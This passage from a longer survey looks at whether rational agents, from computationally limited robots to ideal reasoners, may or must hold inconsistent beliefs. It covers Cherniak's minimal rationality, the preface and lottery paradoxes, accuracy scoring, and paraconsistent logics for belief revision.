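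Almeida and Casals, writing in 2026, still consider exact revision infeasible for large-scale applications. But they also argue that designers can start building the theory of belief bases into real agents, partly because the theory is mature enough and partly because small devices now have much more computing power. Both views can be right if revising an agent's beliefs is usually easy and occasionally very hard. An experimenter can stop a hard case after 900 seconds and record a failure, but an agent that runs out of time still has to act on some set of beliefs.

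## Whether limited computation forces an agent to hold contradictions

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that even an ideal computer running for the age of the universe could not use a truth table to check the consistency of a set of beliefs built from 138 logically independent claims. He assumed that the computer examines one line of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that the universe is twenty billion years old, the estimate at the time. His figure is correct. Light crosses a proton in about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer could examine about 10⁴¹ lines, and 138 claims require 3.5 × 10⁴¹. On the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, 136 claims would be too many.

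Cherniak's calculation counts only against checking beliefs with truth tables, which is a very slow method. The solvers that Schwind and colleagues tested could revise beliefs involving thousands of basic claims. Nebel's results cover every method, but only in the worst case. Without further premises, neither result shows that an agent will hold a contradiction.

### From missed inferences to contradictions

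People miss contradictions that a computer would find at once. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) explains why. A person can draw inferences only from beliefs in short-term memory, which holds about six meaningful items and loses each within half a minute unless the person repeats it. Beliefs in long-term memory are nearly inert until recalled. Someone working through a long proof may have shown that a = b on one page and that b = c on another, and still wonder whether a = c. For the same reason, Cherniak thinks a person's beliefs as a whole are very likely to be inconsistent. There are too many to list, and two that conflict may never come to mind together. But he does not extend this model of memory to all rational agents, and he finds it easy to imagine agents that work differently.

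Cherniak concludes that theories of rationality should require less of agents. We predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, and these predictions would fail if people never drew any conclusions. They would also fail if we expected people to draw every conclusion, since a man who knows that flames ignite gasoline may still light a match to see whether a gasoline tank is empty. So a minimally rational agent makes some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that would help it choose suitable actions, and it eliminates some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies in its beliefs. *The Universality of Logic*, a reply to Cherniak, holds that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, so no correct account of a creature's limits could rank them as too difficult for it. That would raise the minimum, but an agent with those abilities could still miss a contradiction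 spread over many beliefs.

An agent can fail to draw an inference without holding a contradiction, but the failure can lead to one. Hoek gives an example in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*. Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he has not put the two together. When someone asks about Wednesday evening, he looks in his diary, finds no entry, and comes to believe that he is free, which is inconsistent with his other beliefs. Hoek concludes that limits on deduction inevitably make an agent vulnerable to inconsistency. A vulnerable agent will not necessarily become inconsistent, since Joe would have avoided the inconsistency if he had written the party in his diary.

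An agent that cannot always check its beliefs will end up with a contradiction only if all of the following happen:

- It meets hard cases, or overlooks easy ones as Joe did.
- It has to respond before it has finished checking.
- It keeps both the new message and its old beliefs, instead of dropping or setting aside some of them.
- The beliefs it has not checked really do conflict.

Contradictions require error as well as limited computation, since at least one belief in any contradictory set is false. A robot that recorded only accurate sensor readings could stay consistent without ever solving a satisfiability problem.

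### Arguments from difficulty

The first condition is also open to doubt. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, examines arguments that one method of revising beliefs is too hard, so some easier method must be the rational one. His examples come from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986), which argues that people cannot revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because an agent with n beliefs might need 2ⁿ additions to update one of them. Millgram replies that the worst case need not be the normal one. For example, his beliefs about the corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there, and the newspaper might conceivably be a forgery. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links each claim only to those that directly affect it. If the network is a tree, an agent can update it in time proportional to its longest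 path. Structure also makes consistency easier to check, because a solver can deal separately with groups of beliefs that share no basic claims.

*Almost Ideal* (Dantas 2016) measured the effect of such structure in a game where an agent explores a cave, looking for gold and avoiding pits and a monster. The agent can detect these dangers only from neighbouring squares. One agent calculated probabilities. It needed a table with 512 lines when the risks in nine unexplored squares all depended on one another, but only two tables of 32 lines when the cave split into two independent parts. A second agent drew provisional conclusions and withdrew them when it found reasons against them. Dantas ran 1,000 trials for each cave size from 2 to 10. The first agent's running time grew exponentially with the size of the cave and the second agent's only polynomially. Both scored about two-thirds of the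 maximum, so in this game, at least, the second agent reasoned much faster without playing worse.

Harman also gives a reason to leave some contradictions alone even when the agent could remove them. On his view, as Millgram reports it, an agent should revise its beliefs when the gain in coherence, which includes consistency, is enough to justify the change. An agent has limited memory and should not clutter it with unimportant matters. A robot with contradictory beliefs about a storeroom it never visits should therefore probably not spend an hour sorting them out. Harman's rule makes it reasonable to keep such a contradiction, but does not make the contradiction unavoidable.

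Millgram finds two problems with this. First, to apply the rule exactly, an agent would have to compare the coherence of whole systems of beliefs. If coherence depends on how strongly beliefs support one another along every chain of reasons, measuring it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the assignments that satisfy a formula. The rule was meant to save the agent work, but the agent would need a rough substitute for it. Second, difficulty can excuse too many errors. Suppose John fails a mathematics exam because he has a mental block and thinks badly when hungry. In a sufficiently detailed model of John, the exam was too hard for him, but it would be odd to conclude that his mistaken methods were rational. Anyone who excuses a contradiction on grounds of difficulty therefore has to explain which limits count as excuses, and why.

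Millgram thinks such reasoning is better suited to engineering, where a designer with limited materials has to decide what to compromise on. A designer who wants an agent to stay consistent has several options.

### Ways to stay consistent

One way to keep an agent with limited computation consistent is to restrict its language. A robot that stores only Horn clauses, and ranks them without ties, can revise its beliefs quickly and remain consistent, but it cannot directly record that a parcel is in bay A or bay B. The designer might get around this by treating "the parcel is not in bay A" as a basic claim. "If the parcel is not in bay A, it is in bay B" is then a Horn clause, so a robot that finds bay A empty will go on to bay B.

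With this workaround, however, the quick consistency check misses some contradictions. Suppose that, according to one report, exactly one of the lift and the gate is working, and according to another, they share a power supply, so either both work or neither does. The reports cannot both be true. The robot can store them as rules, including "if the lift is broken, the gate works" and "if the lift is broken, the gate is broken". But the check applies rules only to known facts, so it finds no contradiction until the robot learns whether the lift works or whether the gate works.

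A designer could also have the agent store one complete picture of the world, in which every basic claim is either true or false. The computer scientist Hector Levesque called such knowledge bases "vivid" in the 1980s. They are consistent by construction, and the agent can answer a question by looking up the relevant claims. But the agent can't leave anything open, so if it doesn't know which bay the parcel is in, it has to pick one. Ten independent guesses, each between two equally likely alternatives, have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being right, and the agent can't tell from the picture which claims it guessed and which it observed. Complicated messages also remain a problem, because to accept an arbitrary formula the agent must find an assignment that makes it true, which is the satisfiability problem again.

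One of the AGM operations forces an agent to guess in the same way. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1991) cites Gärdenfors's proof that an agent that uses maxichoice contraction to revise its beliefs by a message that contradicts them ends up with an opinion on every question. Suppose the robot believes that the route is usable (s) and learns that it is not. Let y be any unrelated claim, such as that it is raining in Lisbon. The robot's belief set is closed under logical consequence, so it contains both "s or y" and "s or not y". Together these imply s, so the robot can't keep both, but maxichoice contraction keeps as much as possible and so always keeps one. When the robot adds ¬s, it concludes either that it is raining in Lisbon or that it isn't. Doyle calls such new beliefs "clearly gratuitous".

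The agent could instead refuse any message it cannot check in time, which violates the Success postulate. An agent that starts out consistent will then stay consistent, but it may respond too slowly. Messages that bear on many beliefs are often important, and they may also take the longest to check. The robot could still be checking a report of a flooded corridor when it drives into the water. It could queue the report and avoid the corridor in the meantime, but it would then be treating an unchecked report much like a belief, and it may be acting on contradictory information after all.

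Finally, the agent can stay consistent by believing less. In the extreme case, a robot that forgot everything except the latest message would have nothing to compare it with, and would stay consistent as long as no message contradicted itself. Dantas notes that one definition of an ideal reasoner includes a reasoner with no beliefs, and he treats this as a reason to look for a better definition.

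Doyle doubts that believing more is always better, but believing too little reduces accuracy. Dantas scores a set of t true beliefs and f false ones as (t − f)/(t + f + c), where c is a positive constant. If c is 10, an agent with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones scores 0.73, while a more cautious agent with 20 true beliefs and no false ones scores 0.67 because it has given up too many true beliefs to avoid error.

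### The trade-off

Each of these designs gives something up. If P ≠ NP, no agent that remembers what it has learned can have all four of the following:

1. a language that can express every propositional sentence;
2. acceptance of every message that does not contradict itself;
3. a guarantee that its beliefs stay consistent as long as no message contradicts itself;
4. revision in polynomial time, whatever the message.

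An agent "remembers" here if it keeps its old beliefs when the message does not conflict with them, as the Vacuity postulate requires. The condition matters because the robot that forgets everything except the latest message has all four properties.

The proof uses the previous section's example of an agent that believes g and learns "¬g or F", where F is any formula that doesn't mention g. This message is always consistent, because it is true whenever g is false. But the agent should keep g only if F is satisfiable. An agent with all four properties would therefore quickly decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

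This result is weaker than the original argument needs. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible message, but an agent without a guarantee may still never hold a contradiction. It may check its beliefs successfully every time, or happen to receive only messages compatible with what it believes. A designer can also give up the fourth property and let the agent take a long time over rare cases, which suits an agent that catalogues books better than one that drives through corridors. So intractability does not force a capable agent to be inconsistent. Inconsistency is one of several possible compromises, and often a convenient one, since an agent that simply adds each message to its list keeps an expressive language, its old beliefs and its speed.

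### How often updating produces a contradiction

Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, calculated how often agents become inconsistent if they adjust their opinions to one another's without checking that the result is consistent. In their model, each agent has a theory about a few yes-or-no issues. With two issues, there are four states of the world, and a theory marks each one as possible or impossible. A theory that marks them all as impossible is inconsistent. Each agent starts with a random consistent theory, then considers its own theory together with all the others in the group that are close enough to it. It marks a state as possible if most of these theories do, and keeps its own verdict if there is a tie.

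Agents with consistent theories can all become inconsistent in a single round. Suppose three agents are each certain that a different one of the four states is the actual one. Each state is ruled out by at least two of them, so if they all listen to one another, they all mark every state as impossible. When agents listen to anyone whose theory differs from theirs on at most two states, all three become inconsistent from 24 of the 3,375 possible starting positions, or 0.7%.

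Wenmackers and colleagues found that an agent's chance of becoming inconsistent never exceeded 1.81% with two issues or 0.32% with three, across the group sizes and degrees of openness they examined. The chance that a group contains at least one inconsistent agent can be much larger, and reached 16.9% with three issues in groups of 1,780 agents.

These figures are for one round of updating. The risk may differ in later rounds, because the agents' theories are no longer random after the first. If it stayed at 1.81% and were independent in each round, an agent would have an 84% chance of becoming inconsistent at least once in 100 rounds. The agents also receive no evidence about the world, and evidence might bring their theories closer together. And they average opinions instead of revising their beliefs in response to a message, so the percentages don't apply directly to an agent like the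 robot.

In this model, agents with opinions on more issues are less likely to become inconsistent. This is partly because an agent becomes inconsistent only if every possible state loses the vote, and each additional issue doubles the number of states. If an agent instead stores its beliefs as a list of separate sentences, a contradiction between any two of them makes the whole list inconsistent, however long it is.

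### Whether greater capability helps

A more capable agent can check more beliefs, but it usually has more to check. The robot's contradiction about the route involves four sentences. A store of 1,000 sentences contains about 41 billion groups of four, and a store of a million contains about a trillion times as many. A good solver does not check these groups one at a time, and most of them contain unrelated sentences, so the number of groups matters less than how densely the beliefs are connected. An agent that understands its world better will tend to see more connections, and so will have fewer beliefs it can check in isolation.

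Greater capability should also make an agent's beliefs more accurate, which prevents some contradictions. But contradictions may still increase if the number of beliefs grows faster than the error rate falls. An agent with 10,000 beliefs, 1% of them false, has 100 false beliefs. An agent with a million beliefs, 0.1% of them false, has 1,000, and each could conflict with far more true beliefs.

Large language models have broad knowledge, but Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) report in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* that the models' output still has problems with logical consistency. Inconsistent output does not prove that a model has inconsistent beliefs, but a system that relies on that output still has to cope with the contradictions.

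A capable agent is also better at discovering its contradictions, because it draws more conclusions from its beliefs. It may therefore have fewer unnoticed contradictions and more that it has noticed but not yet resolved. More time would help it resolve these, but Dantas argues that, for some important logics, a finite reasoner can only approach full rationality in the limit, as it keeps reasoning from the same information. An agent that keeps learning receives new information long before then.

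## Reasons to hold inconsistent beliefs that do not depend on computing power

An agent with unlimited computing power would notice every contradiction among its beliefs, but it might still have good reason to keep some inconsistent beliefs. Several philosophers have argued that an agent can have excellent evidence for each of many beliefs, see that they cannot all be true, and be right to keep them all.

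### The preface and lottery paradoxes

The best-known example comes from one of the future founders of AGM theory. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. The argument runs:

1. The author has good evidence for each statement in the book, so it is rational for her to believe each one.
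2. She has good evidence that at least one of these statements is false, so it is rational for her to believe that as well.
3. These beliefs cannot all be true.
4. So it is rational for her to hold beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent.

Makinson took his example of such a preface from a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. An agent with unlimited computing power might find the book's errors by checking every proof, but it could not find errors of observation that way. Suppose the delivery robot has a map with 500 entries, each from a separate inspection, and inspections are right 99% of the time. The robot cannot work out which entries are wrong by reasoning alone, however much computing power it has.

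If the errors are independent, the probability that all 500 entries are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the robot's credence that at least one is wrong should be about 0.993. If it believes everything to which it gives a credence of at least 0.99, it will believe each entry and also believe that the map contains an error. With independent errors, this happens once the map has 459 entries. If no two errors ever occurred together, 99 entries would be enough. But if the entries were either all right or all wrong, the credence in an error would stay at 0.01 however long the map was.

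Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle in 1961, which Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, compares with his own:

1. An agent knows that a fair lottery has a million tickets and that exactly one will win.
2. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If a high probability is ever enough for rational belief, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
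3. The same goes for every other ticket.
4. If it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
5. So it is rational to believe that no ticket will win, which contradicts what the agent knows.

In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven names three principles that each look harmless but cannot all be right. Under the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a statement exactly when one's credence in it exceeds some threshold short of 1. The conjunction principle is the fourth step of the argument. Under the no-contradictions principle, it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

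### Giving up conjunction

Kyburg rejected the conjunction principle. Without it, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose but doesn't believe that they all will. Its beliefs are still jointly inconsistent, which Kyburg accepted. The philosopher David Christensen also rejects the principle.

This response protects the agent from explosion, because the last step of that proof combines two beliefs ("p or q" and "not p"). But an agent that never combines beliefs can't do much else. The robot could believe that the door is unlocked, that the ramp is clear, and that the route is usable if both are true, and still not be entitled to conclude that the route is usable.

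In a later paper, Makinson offers a compromise. A conjunction is false only if one of its parts is false, so its improbability is at most the sum of theirs. He calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, like the compression of a digital image, because each use may lose a limited amount of probability. If the robot's three beliefs about the route each have a credence of 0.99, its credence in the conclusion is at least 0.97. But to derive "the battery is full" from the contradiction in its map, the robot would have to combine all 500 entries with the belief that one of them is wrong. Their improbabilities add up to about 5, so the rule does not guarantee that the conclusion has a probability above zero.

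The robot now has to keep track of how many uncertain beliefs went into each conclusion. With a threshold of 0.99, it cannot store "the route is usable" as another belief, because the probability of that conclusion is only 0.97. Its beliefs also no longer meet AGM theory's requirement of logical closure.

Makinson's 1965 conclusion about the author was more cautious than his argument suggests. He tentatively concluded that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so she must change something if she wants a rational set. In 2012 he considered what she could change. Withdrawing the preface would make her overconfident. Checking everything again would take time, and each round would find fewer errors than the last. Cutting statements until she no longer expected a mistake would leave her with a very short book.

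The last option looks even worse for the robot's map. Deleting 42 of the 500 entries would make the robot's beliefs consistent, because its credence that the other 458 contain an error would be just under the 0.99 required for belief. But its credence that all 458 are correct would be only 1%, so it would have lost a good deal of information and still be almost sure that the map contained an error. It would have to cut the map to 68 entries to make an error-free map more likely than not.

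Makinson therefore suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when the smallest inconsistent group of beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would have serious drawbacks. The map easily meets the first condition. Its smallest inconsistent group has 501 members, since dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent.

### Asking for more than high probability

Another way out is to deny that high probability is enough for belief. An agent could believe only what is certain, for instance, but Kyburg replied in 1963 that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Makinson adds that suspending judgement about the lottery can do harm, because someone who won't believe that a friend's tickets will lose may say nothing while the friend spends far too much on them.

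A more moderate proposal is that belief requires the right kind of evidence, and statistics alone are not enough. On this view, the agent should believe only that ticket 1 is very likely to lose. This resolves the lottery case, but the book's author has ordinary evidence for each statement, such as documents and experiments. To avoid inconsistency in her case, one would have to say that her record of past mistakes is merely statistical and so cannot justify her belief that the book contains errors. This is hard to accept if every comparable book has turned out to contain errors. The two cases may need different treatments. *Justification and Defeat* proposes a theory of provisional reasoning that distinguishes them, which Pollock built into an automated reasoner called OSCAR.

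Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory ties belief to probability but keeps beliefs consistent and closed under conjunction. On this theory, an agent believes exactly the consequences of some proposition X whose probability is stably high, meaning that it stays above one half when the agent learns anything compatible with X. If there are finitely many possibilities and X excludes some that might be true, the condition is that each possibility in X is more probable than all those outside X combined.

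Suppose the probability that a parcel is in bay A is 0.6, in bay B 0.3, and in bay C 0.1. The robot may believe that the parcel is in A or B, because even B, the less likely of the two, is more likely than C, the only bay ruled out. Everything the robot believes follows from one consistent proposition, so its beliefs are consistent.

Each ticket in the lottery is equally likely to win, so no X that leaves out a ticket is stable, and the agent cannot believe that ticket 7 will lose. But if the agent considers only whether ticket 7 will win, there are two possibilities: it wins, with probability 0.000001, or it loses, with probability 0.999999. The agent may then believe that the ticket will lose. What an agent may believe therefore depends on which possibilities it distinguishes in the context, and Leitgeb accepts this. An agent can believe of each ticket in turn that it will lose, as long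 as it never considers them all at once.

The theory is more restrictive for the map. If the robot distinguishes every combination of right and wrong entries, then apart from certainties it may believe only that at least one entry is right. It can leave out the possibility that all 500 are wrong, which is 99 times less probable than any possibility with exactly one right entry. But there are 500 possibilities with exactly one right entry, all equally probable, so the robot would have to leave them all out together. Their total probability exceeds that of any single possibility with exactly two right entries, and the same problem recurs at every later stage. If the robot asks only whether at least 480 entries are right, it may believe that they are. Leitgeb has suggested reading the writer in the preface paradox in a similar way, as committed to the truth of the vast majority of her statements.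 Such a belief is sensible, but it does not help a robot decide whether to use a particular door.

### Replacing belief with credence

The robot could also do without beliefs and keep only its credences. It can coherently have a credence of 0.99 in each of 500 independent entries and a credence of 0.993 that at least one is wrong. Molinari (2022) notes in *Imprecision and the representation of belief* that philosophers often use the preface paradox as a reason to prefer credences, and cites Christensen as an example.

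For an agent with unlimited computing power, this is probably the best response, since it can ignore how much computation it takes to keep its credences coherent. Philosophers who object are mostly thinking of other agents. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, lists worries about what credences are, whether human minds contain anything so precise, and how useful the theory is for describing people who break its rules.

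Beliefs and credences also guide planning differently. According to Genin's *Full & Partial Belief*, most philosophers would agree that someone who believes a statement can be expected to use it as a premise in reasoning and planning. A robot with beliefs can plan a route through 30 doors by assuming that each is unlocked. A robot with only credences has to account for a 26% chance that at least one is locked, and compare the expected results of every plan. An ideal agent could do this every time, so the paradoxes don't show that it must be inconsistent, only that it may well be if it has all-or-nothing beliefs as well as credences.

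### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

In 2015 Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued that an agent that cares only about the truth can be right to hold inconsistent beliefs. Easwaran gives each true belief a score of R and each false belief a score of −W, and adds up the results. Statements that the agent doesn't believe score nothing. If p has probability P(p), the expected score of believing it is

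R · P(p) − W · (1 − P(p)),

which is positive exactly when P(p) is greater than W/(R + W). The agent therefore does best, in expectation, by believing every statement above that threshold. If a false belief costs 99 times as much as a true one gains, the threshold is 0.99. This gives the Lockean thesis a rationale, and explains where the threshold comes from.

Easwaran's small case has three possible situations. Let a parcel be in bay A, B or C with equal probability, and let R be 1 and W be 1.5, which puts the threshold at 0.6. "The parcel is not in A" has a probability of two-thirds, so the robot should believe it, and the same goes for B and C. The table shows what happens as it adds these beliefs one at a time, and compares the result with a guess:

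| What the robot believes | Score if in A | Score if in B | Score if in C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in one of the three bays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| … and it is not in C | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.17 |
| … and it is not in B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| … and it is not in A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| It is in A, with everything that follows from this | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.67 |

The four beliefs in the fourth row are inconsistent, yet they have the highest expected score of any set. They also score higher than the first row wherever the parcel is. The robot knows that exactly one of the four is false, and accepts the penalty for the sake of the other three. If the penalty W for a false belief rose to 3, the inconsistent set would score 0 in every situation, and the robot would do better to believe only that the parcel is in one of the bays.

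Easwaran and Fitelson therefore replace consistency with a weaker requirement, that no alternative set of beliefs would score at least as well as the agent's own in every situation and better in some. As Molinari explains, they see the preface paradox as a conflict between consistency and the norm of believing what the evidence supports. If probabilities can represent the strength of evidence, beliefs that follow the evidence will meet the weaker requirement even when they are inconsistent.

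Easwaran says that the scoring rule gives consistency no value of its own, so a defender of consistency may feel that the rule assumes the answer. But the defender then has to say what consistency is good for, if not for getting things right. One answer is that an agent has to use its beliefs together. If the robot combined all four beliefs in the fourth row, it could conclude that the parcel is both in the building and not there, and give up the search. The argument therefore supports inconsistent beliefs only for an agent that is careful about combining them.

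### Default conclusions

The computer scientist Donald Perlis reached a similar result without probabilities in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986). His argument concerns default reasoning, in which an agent draws a conclusion because it usually holds and nothing suggests an exception:

1. Where it has no evidence to the contrary, the robot concludes that a door is unlocked. It has done this for 200 doors.
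2. It knows from experience that such conclusions sometimes fail, and so believes that at least one of these 200 doors is locked.
3. It can recall which doors it drew these conclusions about.
4. So it believes of each of the 200 doors that it is unlocked, and also that one of them is locked.

More computing power would not help, because the robot lacks information about the doors. But its beliefs are inconsistent only if the second premise is about these particular conclusions. If the robot believed only that some defaults fail somewhere, its beliefs could all be true.

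One reply is that the robot should hold the second belief as a probability. If its defaults fail independently 2% of the time, it can assign a probability of 0.982 to the claim that at least one of the 200 doors is locked without flatly believing it, which keeps its beliefs consistent. This is a little awkward, since the robot is surer of that claim, which it declines to believe, than it is that any particular door is unlocked, which it does believe. A defender of the reply can answer that the robot adopts defaults because it needs something to plan with, not because their probability passes a threshold. It can plan its route on the assumption that the next door is unlocked, and use the 0.982 to decide whether to carry a key.

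The reply fails if the robot learns for certain that one of the doors is locked, for example from a warning light that doesn't show which one. It can't treat that as merely probable. If it insists on consistency and has no reason to drop one default rather than another, it must drop all 200 and can believe only that 199 of the doors are unlocked. It could instead turn the defaults into credences as well, or keep them all and try each door as it comes to it, which is inconsistent but often practical.

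Perlis later argued, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, that commonsense reasoners become inconsistent for more ordinary reasons. In one example, a robot believes that a note records the combination of a lock, then finds that the lock won't open. Perlis objects to holding new information in a buffer until the agent has checked it against its beliefs, because the agent has no reason to trust its old beliefs more than the new one, and must notice a conflict before it knows what to put in the buffer. However, an agent with unlimited computing power would notice the conflict at once and could suspend judgement on both sides. Perlis also allows for a period in which the agent fully accepts neither. The example therefore gives such an agent a reason to expect conflicting information, but not to go on believing all of it.

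### How large the inconsistent set must be

The preface and lottery arguments allow only inconsistencies spread over many beliefs. If n beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them is false in every possible situation, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. If a belief must have a probability of at least t, then n must be at least 1/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.99, any inconsistent set has at least 100 members. The robot's four sentences about the route could all qualify as beliefs only if the threshold were 0.75 or lower.

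The proposition "p and not p" has a probability of 0, so it falls below every threshold for belief. Any threshold above one half also rules out believing p and not-p separately. Easwaran's scoring rule rules out the pair too, provided a false belief loses more points than a true one gains. Exactly one of the two beliefs is true, so the pair always scores R − W, which is negative, and the agent would do better to believe neither. This fits a norm that many philosophers accept even if they doubt that all one's beliefs must be consistent together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the norm as a rule that if two propositions cannot both be true, you should not believe both.

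In harder cases, an agent seems to have good reasons for two beliefs that directly contradict each other. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, defends some kinds of inconsistency as rational and discusses a person who has just resolved for the fourth time to stop smoking. Her record suggests that she will smoke again, but whether she does is also up to her, which gives her a different kind of reason to believe that she won't. Whatever she should believe, the preface and lottery cases do not justify believing both, because her credences in the two must add up to 1 and so cannot both be high.

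## Paraconsistent logics and belief revision

An agent that keeps the inconsistent beliefs in the preface or lottery paradox has to be careful about combining them. A designer could build in that care by giving the agent a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every sentence.

### LP and its third truth value

The proof of explosion goes from p to "p or q", and then uses ¬p to conclude q. In 1979 the philosopher Graham Priest published a logic that blocks the second of these steps, the Logic of Paradox, or LP. A sentence in LP is true, false, or both. Negation swaps true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. If we rank the values from false through both to true, a conjunction takes the lower value of its two parts and a disjunction takes the higher:

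| p | q | ¬p | p ∧ q | p ∨ q | ¬p ∨ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both | both |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | both | true | false | both | true |
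| false | false | true | false | false | true |

A sentence is "at least true" if its value is true or both. An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. If p has the value both and q has the value false, then p, ¬p and "¬p or q" are all at least true, but q is not. So p and ¬p do not entail q, and neither do p and "¬p or q".

The robot's contradiction about the route therefore implies nothing about its battery. Suppose that the door is both locked and unlocked, the ramp is clear, the route is not usable and the battery is empty. If we read the rule about the route as "the door is locked, or the ramp is blocked, or the route is usable", all four of the robot's sentences are at least true, while "the battery is full" is false. But the same case shows that the robot can no longer infer that the route is usable, even before the message arrives,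 because its three original beliefs are at least true and that conclusion is false.

Other logics stop explosion at a different point. *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change* (Tanaka 2005) describes Stanisław Jaśkowski's discussive logic, in which a sentence holds if at least one participant in a discussion puts it forward. Each participant is consistent, so one may assert p and another ¬p, but no one asserts "p and ¬p". This logic drops the inference from two sentences to their conjunction, as Kyburg did for the lottery. In Newton da Costa's logics, ¬p is true whenever p is false, but when p is true, ¬p may be true or false.

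### Conflicting reports and true contradictions

In 1977 Nuel Belnap interpreted first-degree entailment, a four-valued logic that also allows for missing information. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) explains the four values as what people might have told a computer about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. The computer has grounds for a conjunction if it has grounds for both parts, and grounds against the conjunction if it has grounds against either part.

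Suppose the robot has conflicting reports about the door and none about the ramp. It has grounds against "the door is unlocked and the ramp is clear", because someone reported the door locked, but no grounds for it, because nobody has reported the ramp clear. So the conjunction is plainly false, which is surprising because one part has the value both and the other has the value neither. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which builds on Belnap's logic, describes this as a pessimistic way of resolving the two kinds of ambiguity.

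On Belnap's reading, "both" describes the robot's records. The door is either locked or unlocked, so one of the reports is wrong. Priest, a dialetheist, thinks that sentences such as "this sentence is false" really are both true and false. Someone who accepts such a sentence as both has no mistake to correct, but the robot does, even if it cannot yet tell which report to discard.

Someone who believes that some contradictions are true can use the same truth tables as someone who only wants to reason with inconsistent information. Girard and Tanaka (2016), in *Paraconsistent Dynamics*, give the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which combined principles of classical electrodynamics with quantum principles that contradicted them. Physicists reasoned with it productively without concluding that everything was true of the atom, and they could do this whether or not they thought the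 combination was literally true.

### Why revision turns into addition

If contradictions do no damage, an agent may seem to have no reason to give up a belief, since it can add each message to what it already believes. The AGM postulates then lose much of their force, and one natural translation of them into paraconsistent logic requires the agent to add every message and give up nothing.

Vacuity requires the agent to give up nothing if the message is consistent with its beliefs. In LP every message passes that test, because there is a state in which every basic claim is both true and false, and every sentence is at least true there. So the agent never has to give up a belief. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP*, show that weakening Vacuity does not solve this problem. Suppose we require only that learning a logical truth changes nothing,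 and keep the two supplementary postulates. In LP those postulates together imply that revising by "p and q" always has the same result as revising by p and then adding q. If p is a logical truth, revising by p changes nothing, so revising by q is the same as adding q.

Tanaka found the same collapse of revision into addition in other logics by ranking possible states by their closeness to the agent's beliefs. A classical agent that learns p moves to the closest states in which p is true. In the relevant logics he considers, and in one of da Costa's, every message is true in some state that already fits the agent's beliefs, so the agent never has to look further. The resulting revision satisfies every basic and supplementary AGM postulate he tests except Consistency. In discussive logic, revision differs from addition, but one supplementary postulate fails.

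An agent that only adds messages cannot correct a mistake. If an inspector tries the door and finds it locked, the robot should stop believing that the door is unlocked, even if its logic would let it believe both. According to Girard and Tanaka, when nothing favours p over ¬p, accepting both for the time being may be the most rational response, but good evidence for one side can oblige the agent to reject the other. Priest has proposed choosing among revised theories by several criteria, including simplicity, explanatory power and consistency. His proposal allows an agent to give up beliefs, but Girard and Tanaka report that it violates all of the AGM revision postulates.

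### Making room for correction

The earliest repair kept the structure of AGM theory and changed only its logic. Using first-degree entailment, the logic behind Belnap's four values, Restall and Slaney (1995) proved in *Realistic Belief Revision* that the standard representation theorems, which match sets of postulates with explicit constructions, still hold for paraconsistent belief revision. They also gave conditions under which revision preserves consistency, and their model lets an agent remove its inconsistencies gradually. Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro (2017), in *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change*, note that Restall and Slaney's contraction does not satisfy the recovery postulate, which says that an agent that gives up p and then adds it back regains all its old beliefs. This is a minor drawback, since many critics reject recovery in the classical theory too. A more serious problem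 is that a representation theorem does not guarantee that revision ever removes anything, which Girard and Tanaka still considered an open problem in 2016.

They revise a ranking of possible states instead of a set of sentences. Suppose the robot finds it most plausible that the lift works and the stairs are empty. In the states it ranks lower, the lift is either broken or both broken and working, and the stairs are crowded. When the robot learns that the lift is broken, it moves the states in which this is true, even if it is also false, to the top of its ranking. It now believes that the stairs are crowded and no longer believes that they are empty, so it has given up an earlier belief as well as adding the message.

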